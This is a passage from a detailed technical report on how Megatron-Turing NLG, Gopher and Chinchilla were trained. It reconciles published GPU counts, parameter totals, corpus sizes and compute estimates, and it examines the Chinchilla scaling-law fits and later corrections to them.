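| CC-Stories | 5.3 billion | 0.9% | 0.5 |
| NIH ExPorter | 0.3 billion | 0.2% | 1.8 |

Only about a quarter of the documents in the two new snapshots were in English and had any text left after the developers stripped out the web code. A classifier then scored these documents for similarity to OpenWebText2, Wikipedia and books, and the developers used the scores to filter out around 80 percent of the remaining text. Removing near-duplicates left 151 billion tokens, just over the developers' goal of 150 billion.

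The epoch counts confirm that the model trained on 270 billion tokens, not the full 339 billion. OpenWebText2 supplied 19.3 percent of the 270 billion, or 52 billion tokens, which is 3.5 times the dataset's size. The published figure is 3.6 because the developers held back 2 percent of the data for testing. With 339 billion training tokens, the model would have gone through OpenWebText2 about 4.5 times.

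The developers may once have planned a longer training run. They set the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters, to fall gradually over 340 billion tokens, almost exactly the size of the corpus. They stopped at 270 billion, though they also call that number their target.

The sources add up to about 200 billion distinct tokens and 70 billion repeats. By the same calculation, GPT-3 processed about 238 billion distinct tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had three times as many parameters but was trained on somewhat less text, only 0.51 tokens per parameter compared with 1.7 for GPT-3. In their October 2021 announcement, Microsoft and Nvidia presented this as evidence that larger models learn faster. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper argued a few months later that models like this one were trained on far too little data.

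### How many GPUs trained it

The largest GPU count cited for the training run, 4,480, is the total in Selene, the Nvidia supercomputer used to train the model. Selene had 560 servers with eight A100s each. VentureBeat's *Nvidia makes massive language model available to enterprises* (2021) reports that the model trained across all 560 servers, but later confuses servers with GPUs and gives Selene 560 GPUs. Microsoft and Nvidia's paper describes the whole machine but doesn't state how much of it the run used. An AI-generated summary now above Nvidia's copy of the announcement lists a Microsoft Azure supercomputer as a second training machine, but the announcement mentions Azure only as a similar system.

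The paper reports three speed tests of the full model. In the table below, the step times and speeds are the developers' measurements. The other columns follow from these and the batch size, assuming one sequence per microbatch.

| GPUs | Copies of the model | Sequences per copy | Pipeline efficiency | Seconds per step | TeraFLOP/s per GPU | Days for 270 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
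| 2,240 | 8 | 240 | 87.6% | 60.1 | 126 | 48 |
| 2,800 | 10 | 192 | 85.0% | 50.2 | 121 | 40 |
| 3,360 | 12 | 160 | 82.5% | 44.4 | 113 | 35 |

Using 50 percent more GPUs (3,360 instead of 2,240) makes training only 35 percent faster. More than half of the lost speed per GPU comes from the pipeline, because each copy of the model has fewer sequences to keep its GPUs busy.

Outside accounts disagree about which of these sizes Microsoft and Nvidia used. Narang and Chowdhery (2022) give 2,240 GPUs in the blog post *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*. They worked at Google and cite no source, so they may have taken the number from the first speed test. The summary of an Nvidia talk on the website of @Scale, an engineering conference series, describes training the model on a machine "with over 3,000 A100 GPUs". That could mean the 3,360 of the largest test, or it could be a loose description of Selene.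 The same summary mentions 3,072 GPUs, which were used in a separate test with a trillion-parameter model.

The GPU counts from separate tests of 530-billion-parameter models are easy to confuse with the count for the training run. Nvidia's test in the spring of 2021 used 2,520 GPUs. Microsoft later ran a benchmark with a model of this size on 175 Azure virtual machines, which had 1,400 GPUs in total. *MegaScale* (2024) used a 530-billion-parameter model to compare two training systems.

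Over the first 12 billion tokens, the developers raised the batch size from 32 sequences to 1,920, in increments of 32. Nvidia's software normally gives every copy of the model an equal share of the batch. Eight or sixteen copies can divide 32 sequences equally, but ten or twelve can't. The run therefore probably started on either 2,240 GPUs or 4,480, which is all of Selene.

The length of the run suggests that training did not use the whole machine. Kari Briski, a vice president at Nvidia, told VentureBeat that training took six weeks, but 4,480 GPUs would have needed only about four. Six weeks, or 42 days, is closest to the 40 days that 2,800 GPUs would have needed, but it isn't far from the 48 days for 2,240. Briski's figure is also weak evidence because she may have been thinking of Nvidia's spring estimate, which was also 42 days, for training on 300 billion tokens with 2,240 GPUs.

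The run may have started on 2,240 GPUs and moved to 3,360 about halfway through. This is a guess, but it would fit the batch sizes, the six weeks and the "over 3,000". The best single figure is 2,240, though a range of 2,240 to 3,360 would be safer in a table.

### Two totals for the same run

The total compute doesn't depend on which GPU count is right. From the parameters and tokens, the 6ND rule gives:

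6 × 529.6 billion × 270 billion = 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP

The other method starts from the speed tests. A full batch has 1,920 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so 270 billion tokens take about 68,700 steps. At 60.1 seconds each, that is 4.13 million seconds, or 48 days. (The smaller batches at the start would add about a day.) With 2,240 GPUs at 126 teraFLOP/s, the total is:

2,240 × 4.13 × 10⁶ s × 126 × 10¹² FLOP/s = 1.17 × 10²⁴ FLOP

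This is 36 percent more than the first total, and nearly all of the difference is recomputation. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* gives the formula Nvidia used to count the operations in one training step, and it includes the second forward pass:

FLOP per step = 96 × B × s × l × h² × (1 + s/6h + V/16lh)

B is the number of sequences in the batch, s the sequence length, l the number of layers, h the width and V the vocabulary size. For Megatron-Turing NLG, the formula gives 1.69 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Dividing by 60.1 seconds and 2,240 GPUs gives 126 teraFLOP/s, the published speed. Counting only the arithmetic that the model requires would give 94 teraFLOP/s. So the published speed must include recomputed work, though the developers don't mention this next to the number.

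Recomputation adds a third, raising the total from 8.6 × 10²³ to 1.14 × 10²⁴. The comparisons between tokens in the attention blocks and the final step that produces probabilities together add almost 2 percent, and the remaining difference is due to rounding.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Nvidia calculated the number of operations from the model's dimensions instead of counting them on the chips. It then divided that number by the measured time to get the speed, so multiplying the speed by the time returns the calculated number. The tests on 2,800 and 3,360 GPUs give the same total for the same reason. The step time was measured, and it can be used to check utilisation. The GPUs reached 40 percent of their peak rate counting recomputed work and 30 percent without it, and both figures are plausible for the period.

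Mixing the two ways of counting can make the training run look shorter or larger than it was. Dividing the 6ND total of 8.6 × 10²³ by 126 teraFLOP/s per GPU gives 35 days on 2,240 GPUs instead of 48. Comparing 1.17 × 10²⁴, which includes recomputation, with GPT-3's published 3.14 × 10²³, which doesn't, gives a ratio of 3.7 instead of 2.7. The 6ND total is the appropriate figure for comparing models.

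The 126 teraFLOP/s was also well below the 163 that Nvidia had reached in the spring with a model of this size on 2,520 GPUs. That test used an interleaved schedule, in which each server holds several separate groups of layers instead of one continuous block, so the pipeline fills and empties faster. The schedule requires the number of microbatches per copy to be a multiple of the number of pipeline stages. The spring test met this condition, with 280 microbatches per copy and 35 stages. At one sequence per microbatch, a batch of 1,920 can't meet it with 8, 10 or 12 copies. This probably explains some, but not all, of the lower speed.

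In May 2022, Korthikanti and colleagues showed that better software could shorten training. They recomputed only the parts of the attention block that take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic, which for this model saved 65 percent of the memory for intermediate results and added only 1.6 percent more FLOP. They also split more of the intermediate results across the eight GPUs of a server. At the speed they measured on 2,240 A100s, training on 270 billion tokens would take about 27 days.

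### The "largest monolithic" model

Microsoft and Nvidia called Megatron-Turing NLG the largest "monolithic" language model trained to date. They used "monolithic" to mean dense, as opposed to mixture-of-experts models, some of which already had more than a trillion parameters in total. The developers acknowledged these models in their paper but doubted that they used each parameter as well as dense models do.

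The word "trained" also matters, because Nvidia had already run a larger dense model. Its spring tests included one with 1,008 billion parameters on 3,072 GPUs. According to Nvidia's *Scaling Language Model Training to a Trillion Parameters Using Megatron*, the company ran its test models for only a few hundred steps to measure their speed. Even 500 steps of the trillion-parameter model would have covered about 3 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the 450 billion Nvidia assumed full training would need.

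With both qualifications, the record lasted six months, until Google announced PaLM in April 2022. PaLM is a dense model with 540 billion parameters, about 2 percent more than Megatron-Turing NLG.

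## Gopher: a fully documented run, published a year late

DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, announced Gopher in December 2021, two months after Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG. Gopher is a dense model with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. The run took 920 hours on 4,096 TPU v3 chips. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud et al., 2021) gives all of these figures. For GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Megatron-Turing NLG, outsiders have to estimate the chip count or the length of the run, and usually both.

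### A year between training and announcement

DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, according to the paper's appendix on energy use, and the model's fact sheet dates the model to December 2020. The run lasted just over 38 days, so it must have started by about 23 November to finish before New Year. DeepMind collected the web pages and code for the training data that same November, at most a few weeks before training began.

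Gopher was already a year old when DeepMind announced it. *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021), the post that announced the model, doesn't give the training dates. Its examples of Gopher's confident mistakes include a wrong answer about who won the women's US Open in 2021, which was played after DeepMind had collected the training data.

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* estimates that DeepMind could have published the Gopher paper nine months earlier. It attributes the delay partly to a wish to hold back wide access to a powerful model.

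DeepMind trained Gopher before Microsoft and Nvidia trained Megatron-Turing NLG, but published it later. Megatron-Turing NLG's data includes a web snapshot from 2021, so its training can't have started until after Gopher was finished. In order of training, sizes rise from 175 billion parameters for GPT-3 to 280 billion for Gopher and 530 billion for Megatron-Turing NLG. A chart arranged by publication date makes it look as if the largest developers had started to scale back, because Gopher comes after Megatron-Turing NLG and is about half its size.

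The growth rate also depends on which date is used for Gopher. Gopher has 1.6 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and took 1.6 times as much compute to train. That is growth of about 1.4 times a year over the 18 months between the two publications, or about 2.2 times a year over the seven months from GPT-3's publication to the end of Gopher's training.

The second rate is probably too high, because it uses a publication date for one model and a training date for the other. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months earlier, in January 2020. Counting from January gives a rate of 1.7 times a year, though that date is hard to reconcile with Patterson and colleagues' table, which places GPT-3's training in 2020. Training dates better measure how fast developers scaled up, but only if they are available for both models.

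The publication delay also affects hardware comparisons. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists the chip counts of training runs by publication date, so Gopher's 4,096 chips count towards December 2021. Gopher's hardware also looks a generation old, because Google had announced the TPU v4 earlier that year.

### The missing 22 billion parameters

Gopher has 80 layers and a width of 16,384. The usual formula gives 12 × 80 × 16,384² parameters in the layers, or 257.7 billion. The token table, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, adds only 0.5 billion, so the total is almost 22 billion short of 280 billion.

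The difference comes from how Gopher represents word order. GPT-3 has a table with one entry for each position in the text. Rae and colleagues instead used relative positions, a method by Dai and colleagues in which the attention block uses the distance between two tokens. This adds a square matrix to every layer, with sides equal to the model's width, so the 12 in the formula becomes 13.

DeepMind trained five smaller models with the same design, so this explanation can be tested. Both calculated columns below include the token table.

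| Published size | Layers | Width | Calculated with 12 | Calculated with 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 8 | 512 | 41.5 million | 43.6 million |
| 117 million | 12 | 768 | 109.5 million | 116.6 million |
| 417 million | 12 | 1,536 | 388.9 million | 417.2 million |
| 1.4 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 1.27 billion | 1.37 billion |
| 7.1 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 6.57 billion | 7.11 billion |
| 280 billion | 80 | 16,384 | 258.2 billion | 279.7 billion |

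With 13, the formula matches all six published sizes after rounding. With 12, it matches none of them.

### MassiveText

DeepMind built its own corpus, MassiveText, which holds 2.35 trillion tokens, or about 10.5 terabytes of text. That is nearly five times as many tokens as GPT-3's corpus and seven times as many as Megatron-Turing NLG's. The first three columns of figures below come from the paper, and the last two are calculated from the shares and the 300 billion training tokens.

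| Source | Size | Tokens collected | Share of training | Tokens processed | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MassiveWeb (web pages) | 1.9 TB | 506 billion | 48% | 144 billion | 0.28 |
| Books | 2.1 TB | 560 billion | 27% | 81 billion | 0.14 |
| C4 (web pages) | 0.75 TB | 182 billion | 10% | 30 billion | 0.16 |
| News | 2.7 TB | 676 billion | 10% | 30 billion | 0.04 |
| GitHub (code) | 3.1 TB | 422 billion | 3% | 9 billion | 0.02 |
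| Wikipedia | 0.001 TB | 4 billion | 2% | 6 billion | 1.5 |

The token counts add up to 2,350 billion. Gopher trained on 300 billion tokens, equal to 12.8 percent of that total, which matches the figure in the paper. Wikipedia is the only source it trained on more than once. GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG each needed more than 60 billion repeated tokens to reach a similar total, while almost none of Gopher's text had to be repeated.

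Rae and colleagues chose the shares by experiment. They fixed Wikipedia at 2 percent, to get at least one full pass through it, and code at 3 percent. They tried seven ways of dividing the remaining 95 percent and measured how well the resulting models predicted text from four test collections. The best all-round division was 50 percent MassiveWeb, 30 percent books, 10 percent news and 10 percent C4. That should give books 28.5 percent of the total, but the table lists 27 percent, possibly to make the rounded shares add up to 100.

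DeepMind mostly used simple rules to select web pages. OpenAI and Nvidia had used quality classifiers, but DeepMind was concerned that this could remove some dialects and writing styles. Under its rules, a page had to have between 50 and 100,000 words, for example, with an average word length of 3 to 10 characters, and contain at least two common English words such as "the" and "with". Other rules removed pages with a lot of repetition. DeepMind also removed near-duplicate documents from every source except Wikipedia and GitHub.

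Three numbers in the description of the corpus look wrong, though none of them affects the training tokens:

- The paper gives MassiveText 2.35 billion documents, but the counts for the six sources add up to 2.2 billion. Someone probably copied the digits from the 2.35 trillion tokens.
- Wikipedia's 4 billion tokens can't fit into 0.001 terabytes, which would be a quarter of a byte per token. At the 4.18 bytes per token that DeepMind measured for Wikipedia, they take up about 0.017 terabytes.
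- GitHub's 422 billion tokens should take up about 0.9 terabytes at the measured 2.07 bytes per token, not 3.1. The other four sources fit their measured rates to within about 12 percent.

By the same measurements, Gopher's 300 billion tokens come to about 1.26 terabytes of text, close to GPT-3's 1.3 and well below Jurassic-1's 1.8.

### Four compute figures for one run

Published totals for Gopher's training compute range from 5.0 × 10²³ to 6.31 × 10²³ FLOP. The 6ND rule gives 6 × 280 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or 5.04 × 10²³ FLOP.

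DeepMind's own figure is the highest. Rae and colleagues include recomputed work because they wanted to report the operations the chips performed. They also count padding, the filler tokens that bring short texts up to a fixed length, but only for tests of the finished model. In training, they avoided padding by joining short documents together. All the tests together took 4.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1 percent of the training total.

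The paper gives 33 percent as the computation added by recomputation, which would raise the 6ND figure from 5.04 × 10²³ to 6.72 × 10²³. The published total, 6.31 × 10²³, is only 25 percent higher. For three of the smaller models, which needed no recomputation, the 6ND rule reproduces the published totals to the last digit, so the discrepancy comes from how DeepMind counted Gopher's recomputation or from something else specific to the largest model. The software may have recalculated only about three-quarters of the forward pass.

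A few months later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) gave Gopher's total as 5.76 × 10²³ in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind paper that introduced Chinchilla, a smaller model trained on the same compute budget. They attribute the difference from 6.3 × 10²³ to a "slightly more accurate calculation" and print the formula. It counts the matrix arithmetic, the comparisons between tokens in the attention block, and the vocabulary steps at either end of the model, but not recomputation.

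But with Gopher's published dimensions and 300 billion tokens, that formula gives 4.75 × 10²³, not 5.76 × 10²³. The result is below the 6ND figure mainly because the formula leaves out the extra position matrices. Leaving them out is defensible, since they operate on distances between tokens, and sequences that the chips process together can share the results. Hoffmann and colleagues also compare their formula with the 6ND rule for six smaller models and find ratios between 0.99 and 1.10. For Gopher, 5.76 × 10²³ would be a ratio of 1.14.

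Adding a third to 4.75 × 10²³ gives 6.34 × 10²³, very close to the Gopher paper's 6.31 × 10²³. DeepMind may have arrived at its figure this way, although its totals for the smaller models do include the position matrices. No similar adjustment explains 5.76 × 10²³.

The last figure comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which lists 5.46 × 10²³ FLOP and 325 billion training tokens. The compute is exactly what the 6ND rule gives for that many tokens, so the only real disagreement is about the number of tokens. The paper doesn't explain the 325 billion. Two of Gopher's developers, Sebastian Borgeaud and Oriol Vinyals, are co-authors, so it could reflect inside knowledge. But another table in the same paper uses 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher, which implies 300 billion tokens, the number given in both DeepMind papers.

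| Training compute | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 6.31 × 10²³ | Rae and colleagues | Required arithmetic plus recomputation |
| 5.76 × 10²³ | Hoffmann and colleagues | Supposedly required arithmetic only, but their formula gives less |
| 5.46 × 10²³ | Wei and colleagues | 6ND with 325 billion tokens |
| 5.04 × 10²³ | 6ND rule | 6ND with 300 billion tokens |
| 4.75 × 10²³ | Hoffmann formula, recalculated | Required arithmetic without the position matrices |

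As with Megatron-Turing NLG, the 6ND total is the one to use for comparisons, because DeepMind's figure of 6.31 × 10²³ would make Gopher's run look twice as large as GPT-3's instead of 1.6 times as large.

### Chips, hours and utilisation

The paper's carbon estimate confirms that the 920 hours apply to all 4,096 chips. Rae and colleagues assume 283 watts per chip, 8 percent extra for running the data centre, and 0.33 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Running 4,096 chips for 920 hours would then use about 1,150 megawatt-hours and emit their published total of 380 tonnes.

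At the TPU v3's peak rate, the chips could have performed:

4,096 × 3.312 × 10⁶ s × 123 × 10¹² FLOP/s = 1.67 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepMind's figure of 6.31 × 10²³ FLOPs is 38 percent of this, which is the hardware utilisation. The 6ND total gives a model utilisation of 30 percent. Both are normal for the period, though 38 percent is near the top of the range that Patterson and colleagues reported for Google's TPU v3 runs. Unlike the similar calculation for GPT-3, this one is a real check on the compute figure, because DeepMind reported the chips and hours separately.

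Training Gopher took 60 percent more compute than training GPT-3 but only 6 percent more chip-days (about 157,000, compared with 148,000), because DeepMind got more computation per day out of each chip.

Memory largely determined how DeepMind arranged the run. The parameters and their running averages took up 2.5 tebibytes (units of 1,024⁴ bytes), or 10 bytes per parameter. Storing them would take at least 82 chips, not counting intermediate results. Google groups TPU v3s into pods of 1,024 chips with fast links between them. DeepMind used tensor and data parallelism within each pod and connected four pods as a four-stage pipeline. *Model Parallelism on Distributed Infrastructure*, a review of such methods, notes that DeepMind didn't report how many chips shared a layer, so the number of copies of the model is unknown.

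DeepMind saved memory by storing Gopher's parameters only as 16-bit numbers, without the 32-bit copy used for Megatron-Turing NLG. To keep small changes from always being lost to rounding, the software rounded up or down at random, with the odds depending on which value was closer. Many parameters still went unchanged for many steps, which made the model worse. Later tests on the 417-million-parameter model showed that keeping a 32-bit copy fixed the problem.

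Rae and colleagues also found that the chips spent 51 percent of their time on the main matrix arithmetic. Model utilisation was only 30 percent, so even during that arithmetic the chips ran at about 59 percent of their peak rate. The table divides up the chips' full capacity on this basis.

| Use of the chips' capacity | Share |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic that the model requires | 30% |
| Lost because the main matrix arithmetic ran below peak speed | 21% |
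| Recomputation | 17% |
| Pipelining, mainly waiting for work from another pod | 9% |
| Comparing tokens in the attention blocks | 8% |
| Exchanging results between chips that share a layer | 7% |
| Combining corrections and updating parameters | 3% |
| Other | 5% |

These shares are approximate because the times were measured with batches of 6 million tokens, while DeepMind used batches of 3 million for the first part of the run. With the smaller batches, pipelining and updating parameters took roughly twice as large a share. The pipeline formula from the Megatron-Turing NLG run gives a similar increase for pipelining. With four stages, a 9 percent loss of time corresponds to about 30 microbatches, and halving that to 15 raises the loss to 17 percent.

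Recomputation was the largest overhead that more memory could have removed, and the paper calls it "an immense tax" on Gopher. The relative positions accounted for over 70 percent of the time spent on attention, or nearly 6 percent of the run's total chip time.

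## Chinchilla: a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data

In March 2022, three months after announcing Gopher, DeepMind described a smaller model called Chinchilla. It has 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion. DeepMind trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Gopher. The two training runs used similar amounts of compute, and Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that GPT-3, Jurassic-1, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG all had far too many parameters for the compute used to train them.

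The parameter and token counts come from DeepMind's paper and agree with its other details. The paper gives the types of chip used (TPU v3 and v4) but not how many.

### Why models grew and their training data didn't

From GPT-3 to Megatron-Turing NLG, the largest dense models tripled in size, while the number of training tokens stayed near 300 billion. One reason was the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in January 2020. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts the loss of larger ones. Loss is a measure of prediction error that falls as the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next.

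With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". They estimated that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the best number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore use 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the training data. Kaplan and colleagues also found that larger models learn more from each token, so the most efficient approach was to train a very large model and stop long before it had finished improving.

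Developers followed this advice only loosely. For GPT-3's compute, the law gives a best size of about 310 billion parameters, trained on about 170 billion tokens, so OpenAI built a smaller model and trained it on more tokens. (This assumes that training at a practical batch size takes twice the minimum compute in the law. The same assumption gives 4.68 billion parameters for 10²¹ FLOP, the figure Hoffmann and colleagues derive from the law.) Later developers used more parameters but roughly the same number of tokens as GPT-3.

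Applying the law to models the size of GPT-3 also meant extrapolating a long way, since the largest model in the 2020 experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3.

### Three estimates from over 400 training runs

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then used three methods to estimate the best balance between parameters and tokens.

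For the first method, DeepMind trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, each for four different lengths of time, and recorded the loss throughout. For each of 1,500 amounts of compute, the researchers found the model with the lowest loss and the number of tokens it had processed by then. They then fitted a line through these points.

The second method fixes the compute in advance. DeepMind chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each, so larger models got fewer tokens. Plotting final loss against model size gives a U-shaped curve for each budget, because models on the left are too small and those on the right got too little training. The researchers fitted a parabola to each curve, took its lowest point as the best size, and measured how that size changed as the budget grew.

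The third method fits one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, as in the 6ND rule. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can predict text with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from a limited number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

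At a fixed budget, making the model 1 percent larger means training it on about 1 percent fewer tokens. This lowers the formula's size term by α percent and raises its data term by β percent, so the loss is lowest when α times the size term equals β times the data term. Under the 6ND rule, the best size therefore grows as compute to the power β/(α + β), and the best number of tokens as compute to the power α/(α + β). If α and β are equal, parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate.

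| Estimate | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | Growth in parameters with 10 times the compute | Growth in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Fixed-compute curves | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1 times | 3.2 times |
| Formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.9 times | 3.5 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.4 times | 1.9 times |

The results didn't depend much on the training data. DeepMind repeated the second method and got parameter exponents of 0.50 on C4, a collection of web pages, and 0.53 on computer code.

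The familiar rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from the first method. By that estimate, a model with 1 billion parameters should train on 20.2 billion tokens, one with 175 billion on 3.7 trillion, and one with a trillion on 21.2 trillion. The ratio is 20 or 21 at every size. For a 175-billion-parameter model, the text of the paper gives over 4.2 trillion tokens, which is closer to the 4.3 trillion from the second method. By any of these estimates, GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, had less than a tenth of the recommended data.

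### The learning-rate explanation

Hoffmann and colleagues thought that the earlier study had gone wrong partly because of its learning-rate schedule. Developers usually raise the learning rate over the first steps, called the warm-up, and then lower it gradually. A model's loss drops noticeably as the rate comes down.

Nearly all of the 2020 runs used a schedule of about 131 billion tokens, with the learning rate reaching zero only at the end. The researchers could read off a model's loss after 10 billion tokens, but the learning rate was still close to its maximum at that point, so the loss was higher than in a run planned to end there.

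Short runs therefore looked worse than they were. The best runs at small budgets are short, so this would make training a smaller model for longer seem better. The best number of tokens would then appear to start high and grow slowly with compute, leaving most of any additional compute for parameters.

DeepMind matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each training run, which OpenAI's 2020 scaling study had not done. In DeepMind's tests, a schedule more than 25 percent longer than the run clearly raised the final loss. Until 2024, this difference in schedules was the only published explanation for the two studies' conflicting results, but experiments that year showed that it accounts for little of the conflict.

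### The test against Gopher

The three methods gave a best size of between 40 and 70 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget. DeepMind chose the upper end for Chinchilla, partly because a smaller model would have needed more data.

Chinchilla has 80 layers, like Gopher, but half the width, 8,192. It also uses the same relative positions, which add a matrix to every layer. The layers therefore have 13 × 80 × 8,192², or 69.8 billion, parameters. The token table adds 0.3 billion, for a total of 70.1 billion.

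Chinchilla's training text came from MassiveText, the corpus DeepMind had built for Gopher, with slightly different shares for the six sources. The published epoch counts match a total of 1.4 trillion training tokens. MassiveWeb, for example, holds 506 billion tokens and supplied 45 percent of the total, or 630 billion, which gives the published 1.24 epochs. Chinchilla went through only MassiveWeb and Wikipedia more than once, so about 1.27 trillion of its tokens were distinct and about 130 billion were repeats. DeepMind could more than quadruple the training data without collecting more text because Gopher had used so little of the corpus.

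By the 6ND rule, the compute was:

6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion = 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP

Chinchilla's training compute was 17 percent more than Gopher's 5.04 × 10²³ FLOPs, because Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters but 4.7 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues describe the budgets as equal. Their figure for Gopher, 5.76 × 10²³, is higher than their own formula gives for that model, but close to the 5.68 × 10²³ it gives for Chinchilla.

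At Gopher's utilisation, Chinchilla would have needed about 183,000 chip-days on TPU v3s, or 45 days on 4,096 chips. With TPU v4s it would have needed less than half as many chip-days. Neither estimate can be checked without the number of chips and the length of the run.

The table shows some of the main results. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for BIG-bench, where they are averages over the tasks.

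| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6 | 60.0 |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1 | 54.4 |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 82.3 | 71.6 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 77.4 | 74.5 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, five worked examples) | 31.5 | 24.5 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| PIQA (common sense about physical objects) | 81.8 | 81.8 |

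Chinchilla scored about 67.5 percent on MMLU, higher than GPT-3's 43.9 percent and the 63.4 percent that a group of human forecasters had predicted for the best model in June 2023. It beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Chinchilla also predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile that DeepMind tested, but Hoffmann and colleagues give this less weight because a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen some of the test passages.

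Chinchilla and Gopher differed in training methods as well as in size and data. For Chinchilla, DeepMind kept a 32-bit copy of the parameters, which it hadn't done for Gopher, and used an improved version of the method for updating them. These changes clearly lowered the loss in a test on a model with 680 million parameters, so part of Chinchilla's advantage came from better training methods. DeepMind also had only this one pair of large models to compare, and no runs at sizes in between.

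### Tokens per parameter

At 20 tokens per parameter, the 6ND rule gives a training compute C of 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². The best model size N for a given compute budget is therefore √(C/120). The table compares this with the size the 2020 law gives for the same compute.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Best size under the 2020 law | Best size at 20 tokens per parameter |
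|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 310 billion | 51 billion |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 320 billion | 52 billion |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 440 billion | 65 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 650 billion | 85 billion |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 490 billion | 70 billion |

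Megatron-Turing NLG is the furthest from the newer recommendation. Under that recommendation, Microsoft and Nvidia should have trained a model of its size on about 10.6 trillion tokens, 39 times as many as they used, which would have taken 39 times the compute. With the compute they had, the model should have been less than a sixth of the size.

These figures assume that DeepMind's estimates hold for other companies' data and for models much larger than those in the experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that the best model size grows a little more slowly at large compute budgets, so even the sizes they recommended may be slightly too large.

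### Errors in the fits

The third method's published result didn't fit well with the other two, or with Chinchilla itself. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, calculated that it implies about 70 tokens per parameter. They didn't have DeepMind's data, so they reconstructed 245 training runs from a figure in the paper. The position of each point gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. They left out five runs with unusually high losses and fitted the formula again:

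loss = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

With these constants, the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.51, and the best ratio is around 20 tokens per parameter. At Chinchilla's compute, the formula gives 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, very close to what DeepMind used.

Two mistakes had distorted the original fit. DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the text of the paper, which raises the data term by about 13 percent for a typical run. The more serious mistake was in the fitting. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the procedure, which starts from a grid of 4,500 combinations of possible constants, improves each one step by step, and keeps the best. DeepMind's software averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the software stopped improving the constants too early.

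DeepMind's researchers confirmed this after the first version of the replication came out. It also explained why their range for the parameter exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was implausibly narrow. Establishing a range that narrow would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

The corrected formula helps explain why Chinchilla did better. For Gopher, it puts the extra loss from limited size at 0.050 and the extra loss from limited data at 0.132. For Chinchilla, the two are nearly equal, at 0.081 and 0.075, and their sum is 0.026 lower than Gopher's. Chinchilla used 17 percent more compute than Gopher, but training Gopher longer with that extra compute would have lowered its loss by only 0.007. Most of the predicted improvement therefore comes from dividing the compute differently between parameters and data.

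Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that the second method also has a weakness. The U-shaped curves aren't exactly parabolas unless α and β are equal, so the lowest point of a fitted parabola is slightly off. With DeepMind's published constants and no noise in the data, the error is 4.1 percent if the test models range from a sixteenth of the best size to 16 times it.

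The results can be worse in real experiments, particularly if most of the test models are on one side of the best size. Using data from the Chinchilla experiments, Czech and colleagues found that the second method's choice for Chinchilla's budget would waste 37.9 percent of the compute, judged against the third method. Filtering out unsuitable data reduced this to 12.5 percent.

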